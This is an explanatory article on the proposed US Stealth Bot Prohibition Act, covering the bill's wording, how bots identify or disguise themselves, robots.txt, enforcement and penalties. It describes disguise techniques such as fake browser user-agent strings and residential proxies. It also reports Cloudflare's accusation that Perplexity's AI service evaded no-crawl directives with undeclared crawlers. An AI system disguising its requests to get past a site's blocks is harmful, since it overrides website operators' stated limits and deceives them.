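# The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915): the US bill on undisclosed web bots

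## What is the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, and what is a stealth bot?

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) is a US bill aimed at bots (software that visits websites automatically) that do not disclose their identity and purpose. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican. It would prohibit using an undisclosed bot in a way reasonably likely to damage or burden a website. Separately, it would prohibit disguising a bot as a human visitor for use in connection with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Both the states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, could sue violators. The bill is not law. The House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and two months later *What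 the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, found no further action in the official record. Senators Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a Senate bill of the same name on November 18, 2026.

News publishers lead the campaign for the bill. They object to bots that copy their articles for AI products and that they cannot tell apart from readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) accept that badly configured or malicious bots can slow websites down or knock them offline, and that this happens more often in the AI era, but they note that people also depend on bots to search and archive the web. Brown, drawing on Kevin Bankston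 of the Center for Democracy & Technology, adds security testing, accessibility checks, price comparison and academic research to the list of old and ordinary uses. Any law on bots therefore has to distinguish between them, and this bill does so largely by disclosure.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a stealth bot as one that interacts with a website "without prior disclosure of its identity and purpose". The trade press uses the term more narrowly. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* describes a crawler (a bot that moves from page to page) that copies a site's content without identifying itself or its purpose. Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* adds an intention to hide. The bill's definition requires neither copying nor an intention to hide, so a student's script that sends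 no name would be a stealth bot. It would violate the bill only if it also visited in a way likely to harm or burden a site, or if its user passed it off as human in connection with generative AI.

The word "bot" also comes up in debates about social media and ticket sales, which are different subjects. A social-media bot is an account run by software that posts and replies to people who may mistake it for a person. Disclosure rules for software that talks aim to protect the person in the conversation. For example, the GUARD Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, would make chatbots disclose that they are not human, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Would Ban Chatbot 'Companions' For Minors*. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act instead concerns bots that hide their identity from website operators, whether or not they converse with anyone. Ticket bots buy seats faster than fans can, and Congress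 passed a law against them in 2016, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. The shared name can cause confusion, since Bilirakis also called the new bill the BOTS Act in the Office of Rep. Laurel Lee's *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act to Increase Transparency* (2026). A ticket bot that hid its identity and burdened a seller's site might also fall under the new bill's wording, but the sponsors' announcement is about the scraping of online content.

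### What a website can tell about a visitor

A bot can hide easily because a website receives little information about any visitor. Browsers and bots both request pages using HTTP, a set of rules published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. IETF's *HTTP Semantics* gives an example in which a program sends a four-line request to a server, the computer that delivers the site's pages. One line asks for a file called hello.txt. Another identifies the program making the request as version 7.64.1 of curl, a tool that programmers use to download files. The other two give the name of the site and the languages the user prefers. The server sends back a code that means success, some details about the file, and the file. A browser opening a news article sends many such requests, including ones for the pictures and scripts on the page.

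An HTTP request doesn't have to come from a person. The HTTP standard calls any program that starts a request a "user agent", and browsers are only a small percentage of the kinds that exist. The standard also lists crawlers, household appliances and light bulbs. A site's operator can use the network address, the line in which the program identifies itself, and the visitor's behaviour to guess who or what is visiting.

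The network address, or IP address, is a number that identifies the internet connection from which the request arrived. The server sends the page back to that address, so a bot's operator cannot just make one up. But the operator can send the request through a proxy, a machine that forwards messages for others. Companies routinely use proxies for security or to store copies of pages that many employees want. Each proxy makes its own connection to the next machine, so the website records the address of the last proxy the request passed through.

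A program identifies itself in a line called the user-agent string, and whoever sets up the program decides what the line contains. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Crawlers Can Update Its User Agent String* reproduces one of the strings that OpenAI documents for its search bot. The string begins with Mozilla, Macintosh, Chrome and Safari, as an ordinary browser's would, so an operator who read only that part would think the visitor was a person using a Mac. The bot's name, OAI-SearchBot, and a link to a page about it come afterward.

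HTTP has no step for the server to check this string, so it is only a claim, as reliable as the person who configured the program. Under the IETF standard, a program should send the string unless configured not to, and developers should not use the names of other programs. The standard lists modest uses for the string: tracing compatibility faults, tailoring pages to particular browsers, and gathering statistics. If a program does use another's name, the website can assume that the user wants the pages made for that other program. The standard treats this as a matter of compatibility and does not suggest that it is fraud. It also recommends that an automated program send the email address of the person responsible, so that a website can complain about excessive requests, but websites should not use that address to decide whom to let in. There are stronger proofs of identity, such as cryptographic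 signatures, but an ordinary page request works without any.

A visitor's behaviour is harder to fake, but also harder to interpret. A simple crawler may request pages faster than anyone could read them, or download the text of each page without the pictures. These patterns show up only across many requests, and HTTP treats each request independently. A server generally must not assume that two requests over the same connection come from the same program. The site's operator, or a company it hires, has to work out afterwards which requests came from the same visitor.

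### robots.txt

Website operators have had a way of telling bots what they want since 1994. In that year Martijn Koster, whose site crawlers were overwhelming, came up with a public file of instructions for them, as *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for an IETF workshop, recounts. Search engines adopted the idea, and it served as an informal convention until it became a proposed IETF standard in 2022. The file is always called robots.txt and always sits at the top level of the site, so a bot can look it up before it requests anything else. Three lines are enough:

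```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The top line names GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. "Disallow" with a bare slash blocks it from the whole site, since every path on a site begins with a slash. The last line reopens one folder, because the more specific rule takes precedence. A bot looks for the rules under its own name. If it finds none, it follows the rules marked with an asterisk, which are for all other bots. If the file has no such group either, no rules apply to that bot.

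Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the 2022 standard, that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". If a bot requests a forbidden page anyway, the server will deliver it unless the operator has set up a separate block. A rule for GPTBot also doesn't apply to a bot that uses a different name. The standard comes close to the bill in recommending that a crawler's user-agent string describe the crawler's purpose, for instance by linking to a page that explains it, but nobody enforces this recommendation.

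specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* found that about 13% of some 670,000 websites sampled in September 2026 had robots.txt rules for AI crawlers. Because robots.txt is only a request, operators who want more control install filters, often through companies such as Cloudflare or Akamai. These filters can block a bot even if robots.txt allows it. OpenAI advises advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check both robots.txt and the filters. Filtering bots by name requires long lists. When the publisher People Inc. decided to block all bots, it went from blocking roughly 2,100 user agents to more than 30,000, its executive Lindsay Van Kirk said at a trade event covered by Digiday.

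### Why AI companies send bots

The large AI companies run several bots under separate names, which lets a site owner welcome one and refuse another. Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, a selection of the main ones, sorts them by job:

| What the bot does | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects pages to train AI models | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | none listed |
| Builds a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | PerplexityBot |
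| Fetches a page to answer a user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perplexity-User |

The bots in the table use pages in quite different ways. A training bot gathers material in bulk to build a model that may later answer questions without any visit to the site. A search bot builds an index that a chatbot can use to find and link to pages, which may bring the publisher readers. OpenAI says site owners can allow OAI-SearchBot, so that their sites can appear in ChatGPT's search results, while blocking GPTBot. ChatGPT-User visits a site only when someone has given ChatGPT a question or a web address, and it fetches what that request needs.

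AI agents do more than read web pages. An agent is software that acts on a site for a user, doing what the user would otherwise have done in a browser. It can click through menus, fill in a form or place an order. Better Robots' *ChatGPT-User vs GPTBot vs OAI-SearchBot*, a guide for site owners, treats whether to admit OpenAI's ChatGPT agent as a separate question from whether to admit the company's three bots in the table.

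The companies draw these boundaries themselves and can change them. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl it once, under either name, and use the result for both training and search. OpenAI has also added a bot that checks the pages advertisers submit for ads in ChatGPT, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s Crawler Docs Now List OAI-AdsBot For ChatGPT Ads* reported. In December 2025, the company removed a statement from its documentation that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Publishers who had relied on robots.txt to keep out every OpenAI bot lost that assurance for visits that users trigger.

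### How a bot passes for a person

Rules and filters that identify bots by name work only on bots that give their real name. A bot made to look like a human reader sends a popular browser's user-agent string, makes requests from an unremarkable IP address, and keeps to a human pace. This method is much older than generative AI. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Invisible Spider* (2006) described a crawler that came from different addresses, simulated different browsers and slowed to human speed.

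To hide its address, a bot usually uses a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through home internet connections. Bots commonly run in data centres, and a website can block all of a data centre's addresses without losing many readers. With a residential proxy, the website records the address of an ordinary household. Blocking that address may shut out the people who live there, and the address doesn't reveal whether the visit comes from an AI company or a firm that collects data for resale. Digiday quotes Van Kirk as saying that most unauthorized users of People Inc.'s content eventually resort to home proxy networks. She considered even that a partial success, because the scrapers have to pay for the proxies. Some people have good reasons to hide a bot. Brown gives the example of a researcher testing whether a company shows different prices to different customers, since announcing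 the study with every request could change the prices.

Accusations against a named AI company are rarer than general complaints, because a stealth bot's disguise also hides the company behind it. Cloudflare made one in August 2025. Its post *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes test sites whose robots.txt files barred all bots and whose filters blocked the crawlers that Perplexity, an AI search company, had publicly declared. Perplexity's service could still answer questions about the sites. Cloudflare reported that when a filter stopped the declared crawler, requests arrived with the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. The test is a good one because the service had to get its answers from somewhere. But Cloudflare sells protection against bots, and it had to infer that Perplexity sent the requests, since nothing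 in a Chrome string identifies Perplexity. A regulator trying to prove who sent a stealth bot would often have to make the same kind of inference.

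## What would the bill prohibit?

The bill would prohibit burdening a website with an undisclosed bot and disguising a bot as a person for use with generative AI. Both prohibitions are in Section 2(a).

The text that Lee posted is a draft dated July 17, 2026, six days before she introduced the bill. Brown quotes section 2(a) from the official version as introduced, and it matches the draft word for word. *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026), an essay against the bill, quotes parts of the definitions, which also match the draft word for word. One of the essay's two writers works at the Internet Archive, which runs its own crawlers.

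The Senate bill is a companion bill, meaning that it was introduced in the other chamber with the same aim. Daly and Noble describe it as requiring bots to identify themselves so that sites can block bad bots more easily. People often describe the House bill the same way, but its wording is narrower. The two bills may therefore set different conditions despite the shared description, and conclusions drawn from the House wording apply to the Senate bill only where the wording is the same.

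### Burdening a site with an undisclosed bot

Under the first prohibition in the House text, nobody may "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" a stealth bot that visits a website or online service in a way "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" the site's "technical or commercial operation". Anyone enforcing the law would have to prove this likelihood as well as the bot's failure to make the required disclosures.

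"Deploy" covers whoever runs the bot, while "direct" and "cause" extend the prohibition to people who get others to run one. Brown advises that a company hiring a vendor to gather data may want to ask how the vendor collects it, as well as whether the data were public. When a chatbot fetches a page to answer a question, the prohibition could cover both the AI company, which runs the bot, and the user, who arguably directs it. The bill doesn't divide responsibility between them.

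The first prohibition applies regardless of intent. A student whose buggy script requests the same page thousands of times a minute might violate it, just as a commercial scraper would. The harm only has to be "reasonably likely"; it does not have to happen. Bailey and Vartanian object that the bill sets no standard for deciding what is reasonably likely to impair a website. The bill gives the FTC no power to issue regulations, so courts would have to develop a standard case by case.

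"Burden" is the weakest of the three verbs. A bot that crashes a server damages its operation, and one that slows it down impairs it, but a burden could be just some extra work. The bill does not expressly require a substantial burden. Courts would probably still look for one that an operator could notice. Every request uses a little computing power and bandwidth, so if any burden were enough, the condition about the manner of access would exclude no visits by stealth bots, and courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. It is unclear how large the burden would have to be.

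The wording is also hard to apply when many small bots visit a site at once. A thousand operators may each send a few requests that would be harmless alone but together overload the server. The prohibition covers how a person's own bot gains access, and the bill has no rule for adding up visits by unrelated people.

### What is a site's "commercial operation"?

The bill does not define "commercial operation", and the phrase could determine how much scraping the first prohibition covers. TollBit, a company that offers websites tools for monitoring AI traffic and supports the bill, gives a broad reading in *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026). It considers the word "commercial" important and takes the bill to be about the business harm a site suffers when others take and resell its content. On that reading, an undisclosed crawler might violate the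 first prohibition by copying a newspaper's articles without straining its server, if a chatbot later used them to give answers that replaced visits to the newspaper's site.

On a narrower reading, a site's commercial operation means running its business, such as selling subscriptions, showing advertisements and taking orders. Bots can interfere with that directly by raising hosting bills, distorting the audience figures that advertisers rely on, or reserving goods that real customers want to buy.

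The sentence structure favours the narrower reading, because the burden has to come from the manner of access. A bot that copies one article once has accessed the site much as a reader would, and any money the publisher loses is due to what the AI company later does with the copy. In favour of the broader reading, the bill's definition of a stealth bot covers failure to disclose how page content will be used, so its drafters plainly had later uses in mind. The word "commercial" must also add something to "technical", although it would do so even if it covered only higher hosting bills.

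New York's legislature used different wording in the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which it passed in June 2026 to protect news sites. That bill prohibits using a stealth crawler in a manner that would damage, impair or burden a news source's operation "or otherwise cause" it economic harm (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg, 2026, in *Web Scraping Digest*). Lost licensing income is easier to describe as economic harm than as a burden on commercial operation, so a company accused under the federal bill could point out that it lacks the phrase about economic harm. The argument has limited force because one legislature's wording is weak evidence of what another meant, and "commercial" may have been a shorter way to cover the same harm.

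The broad reading would affect much more than AI. Retailers collect their competitors' prices, as Brown notes, and comparison services send shoppers to the cheapest shop, so more expensive shops lose sales. If lost sales count as a burden on a shop's commercial operation, an undisclosed price bot could violate the first prohibition by helping customers find a better deal. On the narrow reading, the bot would violate it only if its visits themselves interfered with the shop's business.

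### Disguising a bot as a person

Under the second prohibition, a person may not "intentionally misrepresent, conceal, or obscure the nature of the bot" so that it appears to be a human user, if this is for use in connection with a generative AI model or service. This prohibition does not require a likely burden, so as worded it would cover a single disguised visit to one page.

Intent would usually have to be inferred from how someone set up the bot. A popular browser's user-agent string, a residential proxy and a deliberately human pace would together be strong evidence of it. A string that begins like a browser's but then names the bot, as the string of OpenAI's search bot does, would not be. Intent is harder to judge when software controls a real browser, because the software may send that browser's usual string by default. A programmer who never changed the setting could reasonably deny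 trying to deceive anyone.

The bill requires only a loose connection to generative AI. It defines generative AI as AI "capable of generating content such as code, images, music, text", among other things, so a language model counts even when someone uses it only to sort or extract information. If a disguised bot collects product pages and a language model turns them into a table of prices, the bot is plausibly for use in connection with generative AI, although nobody is training a model or publishing AI-written text.

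The second prohibition would not apply to another company that collected the same pages in the same disguise but extracted the prices with conventional software. The shop would receive identical requests from both companies and could not tell which one was violating the law, because they differ only in what they do with the pages afterward.

The second prohibition doesn't mention scraping or specify whom the bot has to deceive. It arguably covers a social-media account that a language model runs while posing as a person, because the account's software accesses a platform, appears to be a human user and relies on generative AI. However, the sponsors present the bill as a response to scraping, and a court might limit the clause to that.

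### Does the bill require bots to identify themselves?

Valerie Foushee's office (2026) and many others summarize the bill as requiring crawlers to identify themselves and disclose their purpose. San Saba News' *Stop the Bad Bots*, an opinion piece from the publishers' campaign, says the bill would require "bad bots" to disclose these things. Stan (2026) writes in *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* that it "would fine AI crawlers that hide who they are". Bailey and Vartanian, who oppose the bill, similarly write that anyone who accesses a website automatically would have to identify themselves, then quote the condition about damage or burden.

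The House bill imposes no general duty to disclose. Running a stealth bot is not in itself a violation, because both prohibitions set further conditions. Brown makes this point and observes that much of the public debate uses "stealth bot" more broadly than the prohibition does. The bill's heading, "Prohibition of stealth bots", probably adds to the confusion.

News/Media Alliance, the trade group leading the publishers' campaign, summarizes the bill more accurately in its *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center*, which lists the two prohibitions separately. However, the summary omits the words "reasonably likely", which make proof of actual harm unnecessary.

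The sponsors' summary is more accurate as a prediction of what companies would do than as a description of the bill's wording. The first prohibition applies only to stealth bots, so an operator who discloses everything the bill specifies cannot violate it, however many requests the bot makes. Disclosure would therefore be the safest course for anyone unsure what counts as a burden. The actual wording would most benefit people who run small, careful bots. A script that fetches thirty pages a day without giving a name would be lawful under the bill unless a court interpreted "burden" or "commercial operation" very broadly.

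### What a bot would have to disclose

The definition of a stealth bot lists two failures: failing to identify itself, "including through a valid and accurate user-agent string", and failing to disclose its specific nature and purpose. They are joined by "or", so either is enough. The list begins with "in particular", which suggests that unlisted failures could also count.

The federal bill refers to the bot's own identity and does not mention the company behind it. The New York bill also requires the company's name, as Martinez and colleagues explain. A string such as "ArticleFetcher/2.0" arguably identifies the software, but a publisher who read it would not know whom to contact. A court might decide that an unfamiliar name does not disclose an identity in any useful sense. The accuracy requirement is clearer, since it prohibits a crawler from using Chrome's name.

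The bill seems to require bots to send an accurate user-agent string. A bot that sent an ordinary browser's string might therefore be a stealth bot even if it proved its identity with a cryptographic signature, which is a more reliable method.

The duty to disclose a purpose covers any proposed use of page content. The bill's examples include:

- text and data mining, which means searching large collections for patterns;
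- search indexing;
- inferencing, or running a model that a company has already trained;
- training a model, or fine-tuning it with further training on selected material;
- retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to a model as it writes an answer.

These are only examples, so a bot unrelated to AI would also have to state its purpose. It would have to do so "at the time access is requested", in a format available to the site's operator. A general notice on the company's own site may not meet that condition. A link to the notice in the user-agent string might, since the string arrives with the request and the operator can follow the link. The robots.txt standard already recommends something similar.

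Martinez and colleagues doubt that a user-agent string could hold all the information the New York bill requires. The federal bill is easier to comply with in this respect because it mentions the string only in connection with identity and allows the bot to state its purpose in another format.

A company would have to disclose every purpose of its bot. If OpenAI crawled pages for both search and training under its search bot's name, it would have to disclose the training too. The bill requires disclosure only of "proposed" uses, and nothing in it holds a company to the purpose it stated. If a company collected pages intending only to build a search index and later decided to train a model on them, the new use would not violate either prohibition.

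### How much software counts as a bot

The bill defines "bot" more broadly than usual. The definition covers any software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" websites or other online sources, and does not mention automation. Its examples are a crawler, spider, fetcher, client, user agent, AI agent "or equivalent tool".

Two of those examples cover ordinary browsers. A client is any program that requests something from a server, and the HTTP standard counts browsers among user agents. Chrome and Safari access websites, so they fit the bill's definition even when a person clicks every link. A podcast app also fits, as does an email program that loads pictures from the web. TollBit acknowledges that the definition is about as broad as possible and welcomes the explicit mention of agents.

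A browser gives its name in the user-agent string but doesn't tell the website why the person wants the page, so it is a stealth bot under a literal reading of the bill's definition. Using one to read a page would still not violate the first prohibition, since that is unlikely to burden a site. But if "commercial operation" is interpreted broadly, a reader who blocks advertisements might be using a stealth bot in a way likely to burden that operation, because blocking them reduces the site's income.

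The FTC seems very unlikely to bring such a case, and a court seems very unlikely to accept it. Courts try to avoid absurd results, and the ordinary meaning of "bot" suggests software that acts automatically. Congress could remove most of the difficulty by adding "automated" to the definition, but it would then have to decide how to treat software that acts partly on its own and partly under a person's control.

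### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not require a bot to obey robots.txt, get a site's consent or pay for what it takes. The sponsors' statements can give a different impression. In his office's *Bilirakis, Lee and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, Gus Bilirakis praises the bill for putting creative work ahead of exploitative bots and "unauthorized use", but the House text does not require authorization for anything. Wicker's announcement of the Senate bill, distributed by Targeted News Service, describes bots as a threat to Americans' intellectual property. The House bill does not mention intellectual property and leaves existing law on it unchanged.

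The bill's supporters expect it to give publishers control over their content indirectly. According to the News/Media Alliance, the bill would give publishers the tools to block bad bots. A site that knows a bot's name can filter it out, and an AI company that still wants the articles may then have to negotiate. The bill would help publishers identify bots, but they would have to do the filtering and negotiating themselves. Disclosure would not give a bot a right of access, so a site could still refuse one that fully complied with the definition.

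The bill has no exemptions, whether for journalism, research, archiving, security testing or nonprofit organizations. It sets no minimum size for a bot's operator or minimum number of requests. It protects websites of every kind, whereas the New York bill covers only certain news sources. It does not make a site's consent a defence. If a shop hired a firm to test how much traffic the shop's website could handle, the firm would be trying to burden the site. The shop would know who was sending the requests and why, which probably amounts to prior disclosure, but the firm would still be wise to put its name in the user-agent string.

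### Four cases

The table shows how the House text applies to four kinds of visitor. "Burden" is short for the condition that the visits are reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation.

| Visitor | Stealth bot? | First prohibition | Second prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI training crawler posing as a browser | Yes | Applies if a burden is likely | Applies |
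| A crawler that gives its name and purpose but ignores robots.txt | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A crawler that gives its name but no purpose | Yes | Applies if a burden is likely | Does not apply |
| A person using an ordinary browser | Yes, if one takes the definition literally | Applies if a burden is likely | Does not apply |

The clearest target is a training crawler disguised as a person. Suppose an AI company collects articles for training with a crawler that uses Chrome's user-agent string and home internet connections. The company has intentionally made the bot look human, and the training connects it to generative AI. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of similar conduct, except that the pages were used to answer users' questions. If Cloudflare was right about who sent the requests and why they carried a Chrome string, the second prohibition would cover that conduct as well.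 If a company instead leaves its crawler with the default name of a download tool such as curl, the crawler conceals who operates it but doesn't look like a person, so only the first prohibition could apply.

The operator of a crawler that ignores robots.txt would not violate the bill if the crawler discloses its identity and purpose and doesn't pretend to be human. Bailey and Vartanian point out that a company could comply with the New York bill by identifying itself and then accessing a site 10,000 times a minute, and the same is true of the federal bill. A fully disclosed bot could knock a website offline without violating either of the federal bill's prohibitions, though its operator might violate some other law. Because the bot identifies itself, the publisher can block it by name. If the operator responded by disguising the crawler as a browser, that would violate the bill.

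Whether the bill would prohibit a crawler that gives no purpose depends largely on the meaning of "commercial operation". TollBit writes that a bot which is honest about its identity but does not disclose how it uses content would not be "compliant". Such a bot would certainly be a stealth bot. But if it made one request a minute to a large news site, it would not noticeably strain the server, and on the narrow reading its operator would have done nothing unlawful. On TollBit's reading, the operator might be liable if the pages went into a product that competed with the site. The operator might avoid the problem by including a link in the user-agent string to a page explaining the crawler's purpose.

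A person using a browser is safe in practice, because ordinary reading burdens nobody and the visitor really is human. This is less certain if the person asks an AI agent in the same browser to shop for them. The website may receive the same user-agent string as before, although software is now choosing the links. Whether this violates the second prohibition would depend on whether the string stayed the same because someone wanted the agent to pass for a person or simply because the agent was working inside an ordinary browser.

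## Who would enforce it, and what could a violation cost?

The FTC and the states could both sue under the House bill, and the FTC could seek a civil penalty of up to $53,000 per violation. Website owners could not sue under it, because the bill gives injured parties no right to bring their own cases (a "private right of action"). A publisher that found a stealth bot on its site would have to persuade the FTC or a state to act, or sue under another law. The bill does not change those other laws.

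### What the FTC could do

The bill would let the FTC ask any federal district court for a penalty or an injunction (a court order to stop). The FTC could also use its powers under the FTC Act, the law that established the agency. It could demand documents and testimony from companies during an investigation, which would help when nobody knows who ran a bot.

The FTC might not be able to sue nonprofit organizations under the bill, because the bill borrows from the FTC Act, which mostly covers businesses run for profit. If that limit applied, the FTC could not sue a nonprofit web archive, although a state still could. But the bill lets the FTC seek an injunction against "any person", so a court might decide that the limit does not apply.

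The bill lets states sue to enforce "a regulation promulgated under" its prohibitions, but it doesn't give the FTC or anyone else the power to issue one. The drafters probably copied the clause from a bill that did give an agency rulemaking power. The draft has two subsections labelled (b), which also suggests it was written in a hurry. The FTC can make rules against unfair or deceptive business practices under a separate law, the FTC Act, and the bill preserves that power. If the FTC used it to write a rule on undisclosed bots, it would be unclear whether states could enforce the rule, since the FTC would not have issued it under the bill.

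Without regulations, companies would have no binding guidance in advance on how a bot should state its purpose. The FTC could publish advice, as it has done for ticket sellers under the 2016 ticket-bot law, but courts would not have to follow it.

### What the states could do

A state's attorney general, or another state official or agency, could sue when a violation harms or threatens the state's residents. The bill counts the District of Columbia, US territories and federally recognized tribes as states. Besides an injunction, a state could seek damages or restitution for its residents, and the $53,000 cap does not limit those. Publishers could receive money under the bill only through such damages or restitution, because civil penalties go to the US Treasury. A newspaper company is arguably a resident of the state where it is based, but courts have traditionally expected such suits to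 protect the public rather than one private business.

A state would have to send the FTC written notice and a copy of its complaint before filing, or immediately on filing if earlier notice was not feasible. The FTC could then join the case, argue any point in it and appeal. While a federal suit was pending, no state could bring a new suit against the same defendant over the same violations. If the FTC sued a scraping firm, for example, Texas could not sue the firm over those violations, but it could sue the firm's customer if the FTC had not named the customer. The bar ends with the federal case, so a company that settled with the FTC might still face a suit from Texas. If the FTC does not sue, nothing in the bill stops several states from suing at once.

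The prohibitions would take effect 180 days after enactment. The FTC or a state would have six years to sue, counted from the date of each violation rather than from its discovery. The operator of a well-disguised bot could therefore avoid a lawsuit over a violation by staying unidentified for six years.

### How much could a violation cost?

A court could fine a violator up to $53,000 for each violation, and that maximum would rise each year with inflation. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports the maximum as the fine each violation would incur.

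The bill does not define a single violation, and the total depends mostly on how a court counts. Suppose a disguised crawler requests 10,000 pages, 500 from each of 20 news sites:

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each page request | 10,000 | $530,000,000 |
| Each website | 20 | $1,060,000 |
| The whole deployment | 1 | $53,000 |

Under the first prohibition, counting every request as a separate violation is hard to justify, because a single request rarely burdens a site. The wording refers to access to "a website", so the FTC could reasonably argue for one violation per site. A company would reply that it committed only one violation because it deployed one bot once.

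The case for counting each request as a separate violation is stronger under the second prohibition, which concerns misrepresentation, because each request that carries a false browser name arguably repeats the deception. Here too, the company could respond that it made only one choice, when it configured the bot.

A court might also count each day of a crawl as a separate violation, as the FTC Act does for some continuing violations. A 30-day crawl would then carry a maximum penalty of $1.59 million. New York's bill sets a penalty of up to $15,000 per day for each violation, but Martinez and colleagues find it unclear there too whether one violation means one crawl or one day of crawling.

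A court would be very unlikely to impose a $530 million penalty for 10,000 page views, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines might forbid it. The theoretical maximum could still influence settlement talks, because a defendant deciding whether to risk a trial would not know which row of the table applied.

The first prohibition also allows a penalty against someone who did not know about the law. Under the more lenient ticket-bot law, the FTC can collect a penalty only if the defendant knew of the violation or if the circumstances fairly imply knowledge, a condition that appears in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against the ticket broker Elite Events. The condition comes from the FTC Act's provision on breaches of FTC rules, and the ticket law treats each violation as such a breach. The House bill does not, and has its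 own penalty clause. A defendant could argue that the parts of the FTC Act borrowed by the bill make the knowledge condition apply, but the argument looks weak.

### Could a company be liable for bots it didn't run?

Companies often buy web data from specialist firms. Depending on the arrangement, a buyer may have directed a stealth bot or caused its deployment, which would violate the first prohibition.

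If an AI company pays a scraping firm to copy certain news sites every morning, it has probably directed the visits and has at least caused them. If it buys a collection of articles the firm gathered last year, it could not have caused those visits, because they were already over. A subscription to a general news feed falls in between, because the customer's payments help keep the bots running but the customer may never have chosen a site or asked for a visit. A court would have to decide how close the connection between the customer and the visits must be.

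The word "cause" does not require the customer to know that the bots were undisclosed. Read literally, it might cover a customer whose contract required the scraping firm to identify its bots, if the firm ignored that requirement. The second prohibition is safer for customers because it doesn't mention causing deployment and it requires intentional misrepresentation. A customer who didn't know about the disguise would not violate it.

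The ticket-bot law deals with buyers more directly. According to the FTC's complaint, a person may not sell a ticket if they "knew or should have known" that someone obtained it in violation of the law. The House bill has no equivalent for data. An AI company could buy scraped articles from a seller it knew had disguised its bots without violating either prohibition, as long as the company had not caused the scraping or taken part in the disguise. Existing law, such as copyright, might still apply.

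Individuals could be liable as well as companies. In the Elite Events case, the FTC sued the firm and its two owners, and the settlement makes all three responsible for the full penalty. The House bill applies to any "person", so the FTC could probably also sue an executive who ordered the use of stealth bots. A company that only supplies residential proxies would be harder to hold liable, because the bill has no clause on helping someone else violate it.

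### How the FTC has enforced the ticket-bot law

The 2016 law is a useful comparison because the same agency enforces it, with the same maximum penalty, against people who also use software and proxies to get past a website's controls. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots* puts that penalty at $53,000 per violation and notes that Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, could in theory owe billions.

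| Lawsuit | Defendant | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Three New York ticket brokers | Settled: penalties of over $31 million, $3.7 million payable |
| August 2025 | Key Investment Group | Judge refused to dismiss the case in April 2026 |
| September 2025 | Live Nation and Ticketmaster | Judge refused to dismiss the case in 2026 |
| July 2026 | Elite Events | Settlement: penalty of $10.758 million, $300,000 payable |
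| October 2026 | REPS & Company | Newly filed |

The law was rarely enforced for most of its history. The FTC and the Justice Department settled three cases in 2021, which the FTC described as the first under the law. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) counts them as the only enforcement before President Trump's 2025 executive order. The FTC's chairman cited that order when the agency sued Key Investment Group in August 2025. The wording of the law had not changed, so political priorities probably explain much of the increase. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could also go unused for years if a future FTC had other priorities, although state attorneys general could act without it.

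The money collected has been far below the maximum. According to the FTC's complaint, Elite Events bought 86,869 tickets to 2,431 events at which it exceeded the purchase limit. At $53,000 per violation, the maximum would be about $4.6 billion if each ticket were a violation, or $129 million if each event were. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) sets the penalty at $10,758,000, or about $4,400 per event, and suspends all but $300,000. The FTC explained that the defendants could not pay the full amount, which becomes due if they lied about their finances. According to the complaint, they made more than $3.5 million in profit from the tickets, so they would pay less than a tenth of that. The New York brokers had to pay about 12% of their penalties, also because they could not pay the full amount.

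A small scraping firm might get similar terms, but a large AI company could not claim that it was unable to pay. The injunction may also affect a firm more than the payment does. The Elite Events order permanently prohibits the owners from using automated software to buy tickets and requires them to report changes in their businesses for ten years. A comparable order could end a scraping firm's business model even if the firm could pay little.

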